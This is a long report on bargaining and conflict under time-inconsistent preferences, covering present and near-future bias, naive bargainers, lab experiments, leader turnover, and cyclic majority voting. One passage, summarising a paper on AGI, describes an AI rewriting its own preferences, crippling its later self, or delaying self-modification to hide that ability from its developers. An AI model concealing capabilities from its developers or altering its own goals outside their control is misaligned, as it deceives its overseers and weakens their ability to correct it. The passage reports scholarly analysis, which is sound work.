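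Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, proved that if both parties have present bias and value every extra unit of the prize equally, Rubinstein's game has only one equilibrium. In it, they agree immediately and divide the prize by Rubinstein's formula, with each party's d(1) in place of its constant discount factor. The theorem assumes that each party foresees how its own preferences and its opponent's will change. It also treats each party at each date as a separate player who cannot bind that party's later selves. Kodritsch published a more general version in 2018.

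The proof depends on what B can expect if it refuses an offer. Let v be the least that B can get in any equilibrium when it proposes, valued at that time. If B refuses today and A and B agree next period on B's worst terms, the agreement is worth P(0) × v to B today. The prospect of a longer delay cannot make B's position worse. Once B's turn comes, B will wait another t periods only for a share worth at least v to it at that point, since it could otherwise settle at once. Seen from today, that later agreement is worth at least P(t) × v, which is at least P(0) × v under present bias.

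Suppose B's discount factors are 0.63 for the first period of delay and 0.9 for the second, and v is 0.2. An agreement next period on B's worst terms is worth 0.63 × 0.2, or 0.126, to B today. To make B wait one more period at that point, the later agreement would have to give it a share of 0.2/0.63, or 0.317. Two periods ahead, that share is worth 0.63 × 0.9 × 0.317, or 0.18, today. B would therefore demand more today if it expected the further delay, so Shaked and Sutton's argument still applies, with d(1) in place of the constant factor.

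Time inconsistency is not enough to cause lasting conflict. Two present-biased bargainers who understand their own bias settle as fast as consistent ones, and only the division changes. The opponent does not need to know whether a party is inconsistent, because the predicted terms are the same as for a consistent party that discounts the first period equally heavily (Schweighofer-Kodritsch 2017, *Time Preferences and Bargaining*).

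The terms may still be very poor for the inconsistent party. For example, a party might take 5% off the value of anything that is not immediate, however short the delay, while bargaining with a consistent opponent. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the opponent loses almost nothing from a refusal but this party still loses 5%, so its share of the prize also shrinks towards zero.

### When delay becomes possible

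A bargainer with the opposite pattern minds a delay in the near future more than one that starts now, so P(0) is larger than P(t) for some t soon afterwards. Schweighofer-Kodritsch calls this near-future bias. Kodritsch illustrates its effect with two players, Od and Eve, dividing a dollar. Od has a constant discount factor of 10/11. For Eve, a reward keeps 99/100 of its value if it comes one round later, but is worth nothing if it comes any later. Her P(0) is therefore 0.99 and her P(1) is zero.

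If Od proposes first, Rubinstein's formula gives him 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, and leaves 0.9 for Eve. Prompt agreement on these terms is an equilibrium. But in another equilibrium, Od demands the whole dollar and Eve accepts.

Eve accepts in round 1 because she puts no value on an agreement two rounds away. If she refused, she would demand the whole dollar in round 2, Od would refuse, and in round 3 they would agree on 0.1 for him and 0.9 for her. In round 1 she would prefer to make Od an acceptable offer in round 2. But both players expect that if she asks for less than everything in round 2 and Od refuses, he will get the whole dollar in round 3. He would therefore accept no less than 10/11 in round 2, which would leave her 1/11, or about 0.09. When round 2 comes, the agreement on 0.9 is only one round away and worth 0.891 to her, so she would rather wait for it. In round 1 she foresees that she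 will make this choice, but she cannot prevent it.

Nobody waits in this equilibrium, since Eve gives in at once. To produce a delay, Kodritsch lets Eve propose first. She demands the whole dollar, Od refuses, and a round later they agree on 0.1 for him and 0.9 for her. Eve could end the dispute immediately by offering Od 10/11, but waiting is worth far more to her. Od will not take less, because he expects to get the whole dollar in the next round if she makes a smaller offer. Both would have been better off agreeing to the same 0.1 and 0.9 split in the first round, so their dispute is wasteful in the sense defined earlier, although it lasts only one round.

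Delay can also occur when preferences are less extreme than Eve's. In an example from Schweighofer-Kodritsch's later version, both players discount the first period equally and only Od has near-future bias. If that first factor is 0.9 for both and Od's P(1) is 0.45, Od opens with an offer too low for Eve to accept. In round 2 she proposes, and they agree on 0.474 for him and 0.526 for her. The delay reduces the prize's value by a tenth.

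Od does not make a better first offer because Eve would refuse it and then demand more, offering him only 0.19 in round 2. He would accept that, since refusing would delay agreement by another two rounds. For Eve to accept in round 1, he would have to give her 0.73 and keep 0.27, whereas waiting for 0.474 is worth 0.43 to him. With first-period factors of 0.9, this equilibrium exists whenever Od's P(1) is about 0.85 or lower, so a fairly small bias is enough.

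Delays can also last much longer. Schweighofer-Kodritsch considers two players for whom a prize keeps 0.999 of its value over each period of delay, except for one future period over which it keeps 0.998. Depending on which period that is, an equilibrium can delay agreement by up to 404 rounds. If the prize instead keeps 0.99999 of its value over each period, except for one in which it loses an extra 1%, delay can destroy up to 99.8% of its value.

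These results show that near-future bias permits delay, but not how often to expect it. In every example, prompt agreement is also an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one the players will reach. Anyone claiming that near-future bias makes lasting conflict more likely would have to explain why bargainers would come to hold the expectations that support delay.

Researchers are also unsure how common near-future bias is. Kodritsch cites experiments by Takeuchi and by Attema and colleagues in which most participants showed this kind of pattern for single payments, but he considers it too early to judge whether the finding is reliable. He also describes how the bias could arise without a psychological quirk, when two communities bargain through delegates who live for two periods and care less about what happens to their community after their death. Suppose each delegate has a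 discount factor of 0.9 and halves the value of anything after death. A young delegate then has a P(0) of 0.9 and a P(1) of 0.45, like Od in the milder example. An old delegate has a P(0) of 0.45 and a P(1) of 0.9, which is present bias.

If agreement is prompt, a community does better by sending a young delegate than an old one. Against an opponent with a constant discount factor of 0.9, a young delegate who proposes first can keep a share of 0.526, while an old one can keep only 0.168. But sending a young delegate also makes delay possible. A negotiator midway through a fixed term of office might be in a similar position if she cares most about what she can announce before the term ends.

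The same person can have present bias or near-future bias depending on how quickly offers follow one another. Suppose someone treats any payment within the next 24 hours as immediate and takes 5% off the value of anything later. If the parties exchange one offer a week, she loses the 5% in the first period of delay, and the theorem predicts prompt agreement. If they exchange offers every hour, she loses almost nothing in the first hour of delay and 5% in the hour that pushes payment past the 24-hour limit. Schweighofer-Kodritsch notes that delay is possible again in such a case. An analyst therefore needs to know both whether a negotiator is impatient for immediate rewards and how long "immediate" lasts for her compared with the time between offers.

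### Bargainers who misjudge their own patience

Many people lack the foresight the theorem requires, and expect to be more patient next month than they turn out to be. Economists call these people "naive" and those who correctly predict their own preferences "sophisticated".

Naivety alone can cause delay, as in the following example. A has a constant discount factor of 0.9. B has the present-biased factors used above, 0.63 for the first period and 0.9 for later ones, but believes she will be as patient as A from the next round onwards. B proposes first. If she knew that she would stay present-biased, she would keep 0.1/0.433, or 0.231, and offer A the remaining 0.769, which A would accept.

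Instead, B expects to be patient in the next round, so she reasons that A could get only 0.526 by refusing. That would be worth 0.474 to A now, so she offers 0.474. But A knows that B will be impatient again in the next round. She will still believe then that she could get 0.526 by holding out for one more round, but she will value that at 0.63 × 0.526, or 0.332. A can therefore offer her 0.332 and keep 0.668, which is worth 0.601 to A now. Since this is more than 0.474, A refuses her first offer, and they settle one round late.

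Both lose from the delay. B's 0.332 is worth 0.209 to her in round 1, less than the 0.231 she would have kept by offering A more. A gets a share worth 0.601 instead of 0.769. B's mistake about herself causes the delay, since present bias alone would have led to an immediate deal.

The example assumes that B learns nothing from the refusal. In a 2007 paper, Akin studied bargainers who do learn. Kodritsch summarises the result as delay caused by teaching, in which a sophisticated party may pass up an early agreement so that a naive opponent discovers how impatient she is and accepts worse terms later. With the numbers above, A can keep 0.668 when it proposes if B is naive, and 0.855 once she understands her own impatience. If two rounds of failed talks are enough to teach her, waiting is worth 0.81 × 0.855, or 0.692, to A, which is more than the 0.668 it would get by settling at once.

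So naivety gives a clearer reason than present bias to expect delay, but the delay in these examples is short. It lasts one round without learning, and with learning A has no reason to continue once B has understood. A long dispute would require B to keep making the same mistake and A to remain willing to accept another round of delay to teach B. To an outsider, it would also look much like a dispute caused by private information, since A knows something about B's resolve that B does not.

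### Laboratory tests

These predictions are hard to test because nobody can assign people a degree of patience. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, instead varied how long each bargainer had to wait for the money. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50, alternating offers as in Rubinstein's game. Each student played ten games and was paid for one chosen at random. Every refusal delayed a student's eventual payment by a week or a month, depending on the student's assigned type, and both players knew both types. Every refusal also carried a 25% risk that the game would end with nothing for either player.

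Kim and colleagues compared three pairings. In the first, a refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. The second was the same, except that all payments came a week later, so nobody could get money the same day. In the third, a refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one of them also had to wait an extra week for any payment.

The third pairing tests for present bias. If discount factors are constant, the extra week should make no difference, because it reduces the value of every possible agreement in the same proportion. But a present-biased player places extra value on money she could have today, so she loses more by refusing an offer than her opponent, who has to wait at least a week in any case. The player with the extra wait should therefore get better terms.

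| Pairing | Average share demanded in first proposals |
|---|---|
| Week against month | 54.1% by weekly players, 52.1% by monthly players |
| Week against month, all payments a week later | 53.2% by both |
| Week against week, one player with an extra week's wait | 53.3% by players with the extra wait, 51.9% by the others |

The differences in the first and third pairings were statistically significant and in the direction that present bias predicts, but they were small. No difference in average demands exceeded 3.5% of the prize, and about half of all first proposals were equal splits. A sense of fairness therefore seems to have affected the terms more than patience did.

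Fairness may also explain part of the result in the third pairing. An equal split there gives one player her $25 immediately and the other hers a week later, so a fair-minded player who is paid immediately might offer the other more to make up for the wait. Kim and colleagues doubt that fairness accounts for the whole difference. Few of the players who could be paid immediately offered more than half, and the share who did fell from almost 9% in the first five games to 4% in the last five.

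The agreement rates matter more than the shares for the question of lasting conflict. Players agreed on the first proposal about three-quarters of the time, and the rate stayed between 70% and 80% in every pairing, whichever type went first. Differences in patience therefore changed the division slightly but had no visible effect on whether players agreed quickly. However, these games do not test what happens when preferences change during a dispute. Each game took place within a single session, and only the payments came later, so players had no time to become more or less patient between offers.

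Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, came closer to such a test. They used games of two or three rounds, some with delayed payments and others with a real one-week gap between offers. In the games with delayed payments, increasing the responder's wait from a week to a month changed first offers according to two of the four statistical tests. Heggedal and McKay call the evidence mixed and the effects small, though Kim and colleagues describe the study as a replication of theirs.

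Responders rejected 29% to 36% of first offers when there were real gaps between offers, and 28% to 36% when only the payments were delayed. This suggests that waiting between offers did not add much disagreement. The evidence is weak because the games with real gaps ran online and the others ran in a laboratory. Heggedal and McKay also did not compare time-consistent players with time-inconsistent ones.

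### Groups whose members differ in patience

A group might be inconsistent even if all its members were consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple who choose whatever maximises the sum of their utilities. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose today's. If both options come a day later, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they choose to wait.

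This happens because distant rewards lose value faster for the impatient member, so the patient member has more influence over choices about the distant future. When a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, P(t) rises with t towards the discount factor of the most patient member. Such a group always has present bias if its members differ in patience and otherwise value rewards alike.

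Jackson and Yariv also prove a more general result. Suppose a group's members have different discount factors, and the group ranks all possible streams of rewards, preferring one stream to another whenever every member does. Then its ranking can be time-consistent only if it always follows the preferences of a single member, or of members who share the same preferences. Any rule that takes account of more than one kind of member, such as maximising the utility of the worst-off member, is therefore time-inconsistent.

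*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment on how people combine the preferences of others. Each participant acted as a planner and chose streams of payments for other participants who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third maximised the sum of the other participants' utilities, and the rest also considered how equally the choice treated those participants. The planners did not have to bargain with the people they chose for, so the experiment shows how people balance competing interests but not how a real committee would decide.

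Millner and Heal objected that Jackson and Yariv's theorem conflates time consistency with time invariance. A group's ranking is time-invariant if the group applies the same rule afresh every day. Suppose Constantine and Patience plan today to wait for the 15 units in two days' time, and tomorrow they reconsider. If they again give themselves equal weights, they once more compare 20 with 19.5 and abandon the plan. If they instead keep the weights implied by their original plan, 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience, they compare 13 with 13.35, as before, and carry on waiting. Their choices would then be consistent and neither would be a dictator, but the weights would depend on the date on which they made the plan.

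Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that their definition matches the usual idea of sticking to a plan only if the group evaluates streams in the same way in each period. The objection therefore limits how far their theorem applies to real groups. A coalition that reopens its internal bargain on equal terms every month will be time-inconsistent. A coalition can avoid this by keeping to an old agreement about how much each member's wishes count, although its impatient members will have more and more reason to demand a new one.

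Neither Kodritsch nor Jackson and Yariv address how the inconsistency affects the group's disputes with others, but their results can be combined, as this report does in its own derivation below. In a group of two members with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal weights in every round, d(1) is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.70, and d(2) is (0.81 + 0.25)/2, or 0.53. P(0) is therefore 0.70, and P(1) is 0.53/0.70, or 0.757. Later values of P(t) rise towards 0.9, so the group has present bias.

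If this group bargains with an opponent whose discount factor is always 0.9, both sides satisfy Kodritsch's condition, so the theorem predicts prompt agreement. If the group proposes first, it gets (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.70 × 0.9), or about 0.27 of the prize. Bargaining alone, the patient member would get 0.526 and the impatient member 0.182.

Millner and Heal's distinction can be used to calculate how much the group loses through inconsistency alone. If the group kept its original weights throughout the talks, it would be time-consistent and would become more patient each round as the patient member's influence grew. Kim and colleagues prove that bargaining between consistent parties also has a single equilibrium with immediate agreement, even if their discount factors change from round to round. Working backwards from distant rounds, in which the consistent group is almost as patient as its opponent,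 gives it about 0.43 of the prize. By returning to equal weights in every round, the group loses about 0.16 of the prize to its opponent, but neither version of the group delays agreement.

The derivation assumes that utility is linear (every extra unit of the prize is worth the same), that the group acts as one player, and that it is aware of its own inconsistency. Linear utility matters least, because Schweighofer-Kodritsch's later version reaches the same conclusion under weaker conditions. The second assumption rules out members who can block a deal on their own or bargain separately with the opponent. Self-awareness may be the hardest condition for a real group to meet. If its members agree on a patient strategy and wrongly expect to keep to it, the group resembles the naive bargainer above and may make an opening offer that its opponent refuses, because the opponent expects the group's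 resolve to weaken.

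## Promises that a later self or successor would break

Many real settlements take years to carry out, unlike the divisions in Rubinstein's game. A ceasefire leaves both armies in place, and a government may lose office long before the treaty it signed expires. The other side has to guess what the actor will want when the later terms fall due, and may refuse a fair settlement because it expects the actor to want something else.

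### A prize in two instalments

The following example is original to this report. A and B dispute a prize that comes in two instalments, worth 1 now and 3 later, and neither discounts the future. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning both instalments for good, and each side loses 0.15 whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 1.85 to each side (half of 4, minus 0.15), while an equal split of both instalments would give each side 2.

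A is willing today to keep to an equal split. But with probability q, its later self or a successor will want everything and will seize the whole second instalment without resistance from B. A can hand over at most the entire first instalment today, so B can expect no more than 1 + 1.5(1 − q) from peace. If q exceeds about 0.43, this is less than the 1.85 B can expect from attacking, so B attacks even though A currently wants peace on equal terms.

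When q is lower, A can make up for the risk by giving B more of the first instalment. B needs at least 0.35 + 1.5q of that instalment to prefer peace. A will give as much as 0.65 + 1.5q if today's A counts as its own gain whatever its later self seizes.

| Chance of a later seizure (q) | Least B accepts now | Most A would give now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Deal |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.95 | Deal |
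| 0.4 | 0.95 | 1 (all of it) | Deal |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 (all of it) | War |

A moderate risk that A will change its mind thus affects only the terms of a deal. War starts when the risk is so high that A has nothing more to give today. That happens at a lower risk if A's present rulers care only about what they enjoy in office and expect to lose office with probability q. They will give up at most 0.65 today, whatever q is, and no deal is possible once q exceeds 0.2.

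A larger first instalment makes peace easier. If it were worth 2, B would fight only if q exceeded about 0.77, and if it were worth more than 2.7, B would prefer peace even if seizure were certain. A binding promise also makes peace easier, even if it covers less than B's full half of the second instalment. If B receives the whole first instalment and a guarantee of slightly more than 0.85 from the second, it does better than it would by fighting, even if A is sure to seize the rest. A later section describes devices that make promises binding.

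The argument depends heavily on the seizure happening "without resistance". Suppose B could respond by fighting for the second instalment, again with an even chance of winning and at a cost of 0.15. That fight would be worth 1.35 to B, so with the first instalment B could expect 2.35 even if the seizure were certain, and it would have no reason to attack now. A change of mind leads to war only if the later A can act on it and B will be less able to stop A then than it is today.

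### A consistent actor that grows stronger

B may also refuse if A is consistent but growing stronger, as in the earlier example of shifting power. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight will rise from 0.5 now to 0.8 when the second instalment arrives. A fight then would be worth 3 × 0.8 − 0.15, or 2.25, to A, which leaves at most 0.75 for B. The best B can expect from peace is 1.75, the same as from an inconsistent A when q is 0.5, so B attacks in both cases.

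Promises that a later self or successor would break are an example of the commitment problem that Powell analysed. This problem is a known cause of war, and inconsistency is a new source of it, so an analyst who has already blamed a dispute on broken promises should not count inconsistency as a further cause. The source does matter for the remedy. If A and its likely successors all publicly endorse the settlement, B has less to fear from a change in A's preferences, but just as much to fear from a consistent A that is growing stronger.

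Power must also shift suddenly for a commitment problem to cause war. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, but Fearon proved that the states never fight as long as a small concession shifts power only slightly. If control of a mountain pass sharply raises one side's chance of winning, they may fight. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute, war requires a rise of at least d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth. States can hand over territory a village at a time, but they usually cannot replace a leader gradually.

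In the example, one decisive fight ends the dispute, so the example explains why a war starts better than why one lasts. The war would drag on only if neither side could win outright and the danger of a reversal persisted despite the fighting. That danger may well persist, because each side learns from years of combat how strong the other is but learns little about a leader who has not yet come to power.

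### New leaders and old agreements

A state has time-inconsistent preferences if its successive leaders rank the same outcomes differently, even if each leader is consistent. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models a crisis in which successive leaders may differ in their resolve, each leader's resolve is private information, and the course of the crisis affects who stays in office. The model therefore combines the two standard causes of war, private information and the inability to commit, and a new leader can be dangerous just because other states don't yet know her resolve.

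*Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) is closer to the example above. In its model, a foreign state knows that the current leader is dovish but attacks her anyway, because a hawkish successor would undo any settlement. Hawks are also more likely to win a war, so a change of leader shifts power as well as preferences. War solves the foreign state's problem only if it is decisive enough to protect the new terms from renegotiation.

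The prospect of a hawkish successor can also lead an adversary to make concessions it would not otherwise need to make, to help a mild leader stay in office (Wolford 2012, *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*). The two-instalment example shows how this can benefit the adversary, B. Suppose q is 0.5, so that B would fight even if A offered the whole first instalment. If leaving 0.1 of that instalment to A's present leader would reduce q to 0.3, B could expect 0.9 + 1.05, or 1.95, and would choose peace. Wolford also describes the reverse case, in which the likely successor is the milder one and the adversary attacks to bring her to power sooner.

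Disputes between states are more dangerous under new leaders, but the data fit an explanation based on private information better than one based on broken promises. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, found that where the parties could expect further disputes, militarised disputes were most likely to escalate to force soon after a change of leader or regime, and the risk then fell. Broken promises could explain the higher risk at first, but the later decline suggests that the two sides were learning about each other.

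Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, studied strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and found the decline after only two kinds of succession: democratic leaders from outside their predecessor's coalition, and autocrats who inherited theirs. Autocrats who overthrew the old coalition should have been among the riskiest if the main danger were a change in the interests behind the government. According to Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, rivals may not bother to test such a newcomer, because he may not last. An heir such as Bashar al-Assad, who inherited the Syrian regime from his father in 2000, is more secure and less constrained, so rivals probe him and he has reason to bluff.

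Civil wars provide better evidence that successors abandon inherited promises. *Leadership Changes and Civil War Peace Agreements* (2023) covers 34 agreements in 31 countries between 1989 and 2015. It uses a data set that scores each provision from 0 (not implemented) to 3 (fully implemented) and gives each agreement's yearly total as a percentage of the maximum. The average was about 66%. Implementation rose after an insider became leader and fell after an outsider did.

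In the Philippines, President Fidel Ramos signed a peace agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996. Joseph Estrada, an outsider to the agreement, took office in 1998, closed the presidential office in Mindanao, and launched an offensive against another rebel group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, from the same political camp as Ramos, took over in 2001 and ended the offensive, and implementation of the 1996 agreement improved. Because Estrada attacked a group that had not signed the agreement, the case better illustrates a general reversal of policy than a single broken promise.

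These data cover only what happened after the parties signed, so they leave out settlements like the one in the example, which a party refuses because it foresees the reversal. If rebels tend to refuse deals with governments they expect to fall to outsiders, the 34 agreements may even understate the danger. In *Changing horses in midstream*, Ryckman and Braithwaite (2020) looked at the stage before signing and found that a change of government leader could help bring about talks and a settlement, but only if the new leader came from inside the regime. They expected this because rebels worry about commitments, although an outsider also brings more uncertainty of every kind.

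A change of preferences can also end a conflict. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* reports that a rivalry between states is much more likely to end when a rival's leader comes to depend on a different base of support. *A certain gamble* (2023) disputes the usual reading of such findings and argues that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end a rivalry. That view fits the two-instalment example, because a conciliatory leader does little to reduce q if the next leader can reverse her policy.

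### When the prospect of a successor favours peace

The prospect of a new leader in a rival state can also be a reason not to fight. Powell notes that a state may attack because deterring a rival forever would cost more than a war to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war. A state has less reason to attack if its rival may soon have a leader who is less expensive to deter.

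The World's *The leftovers* (2021) describes a test of this idea by the political scientist Robert Schub. He used a state's military spending to measure how heavy a burden peace with it placed on a rival, and its recent turnover of leaders to measure how soon it was likely to get a new one. Among states with high military spending, those that had changed leaders twice in the past ten years faced a yearly risk of attack about 2 percentage points lower than those that had not changed leaders. Turnover had no measurable effect among states with low spending.

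Schub's argument holds even if the next leader is no milder on average. If she is worse, the rival can fight then, with weapons bought in the meantime, and if she is milder, it has avoided a war. This is the version of the example in which B can resist later. A rival facing an unpredictable successor should therefore attack early if delay will leave it unable to defend its share, and wait if it can fight nearly as well next year.

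### Successive selves

One person can break her own promises in the same way. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of a hyperbolic discounter that divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until the reward arrives. On Monday the agent prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16, because the 30 is then worth only 15. If the agent promised a partner on Monday that it would wait, the partner would be wise not to rely on that promise.

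The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person with inconsistent preferences as a series of selves engaged in "limited warfare", a relationship between bargainers who share some goals but not others. In *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests* (2001), a chapter of his book *Breakdown of Will*, a woman wants to be sober tomorrow night but will want to get drunk when the time comes. At both times, she wants to avoid becoming an alcoholic. Ainslie compares her will to the "will" of nations in the Second World War not to use poison gas. In both cases, restraint depends on the expectation that one breach will lead to others.

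The agent in the previous example could keep its promise in this way. Suppose it will face the same choice again on Thursday, between 16 that day and 30 on Friday, and believes it will choose the same way both times. On Tuesday, it values taking the smaller reward both times at 16 + 5.33 = 21.33, and waiting both times at 15 + 7.5 = 22.5. It now prefers to wait, although its discounting has not changed. Ainslie adds in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) that people achieve consistency only partially, and that treating each choice as a precedent can make them compulsive.

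Ainslie's account explains how a person with changing preferences might still be reliable, but it is about bargaining within the person. Although he uses the theory of conflict between nations to describe the self, this is not evidence that people with divided selves have longer disputes with others. His account does suggest that a negotiator could look for an opponent who sees one lapse as the start of many, because such an opponent is less likely to break a promise than one who treats every occasion as an exception.

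Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence could have the same problem. If its way of discounting emerged unpredictably from its code, they say, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That inference depends on all discount functions being about equally likely to emerge, but developers or markets may favour consistent ones. They also show that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at a constant rate, which is time-consistent.

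An AI system might also be able to remove the inconsistency from its own preferences, which people can rarely do. It could rewrite them so that it always measured delay from the day of the change. It would then keep to its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why a system might not do this. Its developers may have blocked such changes, or it may prefer to bind its later self by other means, such as leaving that self less intelligent or less well informed. It may also delay the change to hide from its developers that it can modify itself.

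The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not include an experiment or model a dispute with an outside party. Its most useful point for such a dispute, taken from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, is that a system may gain by changing its own preferences if the other side can observe the change. If B cannot verify the change, B's estimate of q stays the same. Even a system that can rewrite its preferences to keep a promise may be able to rewrite them again to break it.

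## Preferences that run in a circle

An actor can keep going back on its deals even if its preferences never change. Whichever deal it signs, the ministry described earlier would prefer another, so it might keep reopening a dispute forever. Groups can be in the same position even when each member's ranking is consistent.

### How three consistent factions produce a cycle

Suppose a state has three factions and decides by majority vote. It is negotiating with an outside party that will accept any of three deals, X, Y and Z. The factions value the deals as follows.

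| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Faction 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Faction 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Factions 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, factions 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and factions 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences run in a circle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this possibility in 1785. Kaye (2019) suggested in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal* that British opinion on Brexit was circular in this way. A later section examines that claim.

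Suppose the state has signed X, and each change of deal lowers every faction's payoff by 0.2. Factions 2 and 3 replace X with Z, which each prefers by 1, for a net gain of 0.8. Factions 1 and 2 then replace Z with Y, and factions 1 and 3 replace Y with X. After these three changes, the deal is X again and each faction is 0.6 worse off. Majorities that consider only the next change will repeat this cycle forever. The dispute is wasteful in the sense defined earlier, because every faction would have been better off keeping X.

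If the process of changing deals lowers each faction's payoff by more than 1, no majority gains from a change, and the first deal stands. Cyclic preferences are therefore not enough to cause lasting conflict, even when nobody looks ahead. The outside party may also be able to stop the cycle by refusing to renegotiate. It is content with any of the three deals, so it has reason to refuse if renegotiating would leave it any worse off. The cycle continues only if the state can withdraw from a deal on its own and the outside party would rather sign a new one than resume the conflict.

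A different voting rule would not reliably remove the cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining members' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, however the members rank the options.
- It ranks one option above another whenever every member does.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
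- It does not simply copy one member's ranking.

Majority rule violates only one of Arrow's conditions, transitivity. Arrow's theorem shows that cycles can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. Majority voting among three factions produces no cycle if they judge every deal on one scale, such as how much territory it gives up, and each prefers deals closer to its own ideal.

Factions can also produce a cycle when they want the same thing and differ only in patience. Jackson and Yariv proved that, in such groups, any voting rule that never lets one member prevail against all the others will rank streams of rewards intransitively for some combinations of discount factors. Impatient members care most about the early rewards, patient ones about the total, and those in between about how the rewards are spread over time, so the members judge the streams on more than one scale.

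### What foresight and a binding signature change

Factions may keep changing the deal in a circle even when they can look ahead. Suppose they know they will have three chances to change it. At the last chance, they have no later changes to consider, so a majority will replace X with Z, Z with Y, or Y with X, depending on which deal is in place.

If X is still in force at the second chance, keeping it leads to Z in the end, while switching to Z leads to Y. Factions 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z by more than the extra cost of 0.2, so they vote to switch to Z, even though faction 1 likes X best and Z least. By the same reasoning, keeping X at the first chance leads to Y, while switching to Z leads back to X. Factions 1 and 3 prefer to end up with X, so they vote to switch to Z. As every faction foresaw, the state makes all three changes and returns to X, leaving each faction 0.6 worse off.

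When there is no last chance to change the deal, foresight can keep a deal in place. Suppose each faction gets a deal's value in every round it is in force, and expects the others to answer any change with one further change and then stop. If faction 3 helps replace X with Z, factions 1 and 2 will replace Z with Y in the next round. Faction 3 would get 3 for one round and 1 from then on, instead of 2 every round, so it votes to keep X if its discount factor is above about 0.42. The same reasoning can protect Y or Z. But if faction 3 expects Z to last, it votes for the change, so the outcome depends on what the factions expect of one another.

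A binding signature removes this uncertainty, and the penalty need not be large. If a clause fines each faction 0.9 for every change, the total cost of a change rises to 1.1, which is more than any member of a majority can gain. If X is in force and the factions face the three chances described above, they would all vote for the clause, because each would rather keep X than end up with X after losing 0.6. They would find it harder to agree on which deal to bind, because majorities would rather bind Z than X, Y than Z, and X than Y. The outside party can avoid that argument by offering the clause with only one of the deals.

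### Control of the agenda

Someone who decides what the factions vote on can choose where the circle ends. Suppose only a chair can make proposals, and she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If Z is in force, she proposes Y, then X, and then makes no more proposals.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that when voters do not look ahead and policies can vary in many ways, such a chair can reach any outcome she likes by putting proposals in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he showed that this requires only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under those conditions, a chain of majority votes connects almost any outcome to almost any other, including outcomes that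 are worse for everyone.

For example, suppose three factions start with 3 units each. Factions 1 and 2, a majority, will vote for a division of 4, 4 and 0. Factions 2 and 3 will then vote for 0, 5 and 1, and factions 1 and 3 for 1, 0 and 2. Two factions gain at every step, but all three end with less than they started with.

Even voters who look ahead can fall for this. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, w, x, y and z. The chair ranks them in that order, and z is in force. All three voters prefer z to w, yet the chair can obtain w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w. In the first round, the voters know that accepting y will lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so y passes.

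The chair succeeds because she can adapt each proposal to the last vote. If she had to fix the order in advance, voters who look ahead would leave her with x, her second choice. Ali and colleagues prove that a chair who can adapt her proposals and has enough rounds gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium if, for each other policy, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. In the example with X, Y and Z, this condition holds if the chair ranks the deals X, Y, Z, but not if she ranks them X, Z, Y. In the second case, if Z is in force, it stays in force, because the only deal that a majority prefers to it is Y, which she likes less. Under either ranking the state settles on one deal, and the chair's control affects only which one.

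The chair's power depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite models by other economists in which voters can reconsider a policy indefinitely and the chair has much less influence. A mediator who imposes a deadline to end a group's indecision may therefore hand the decision to whoever writes the group's proposals.

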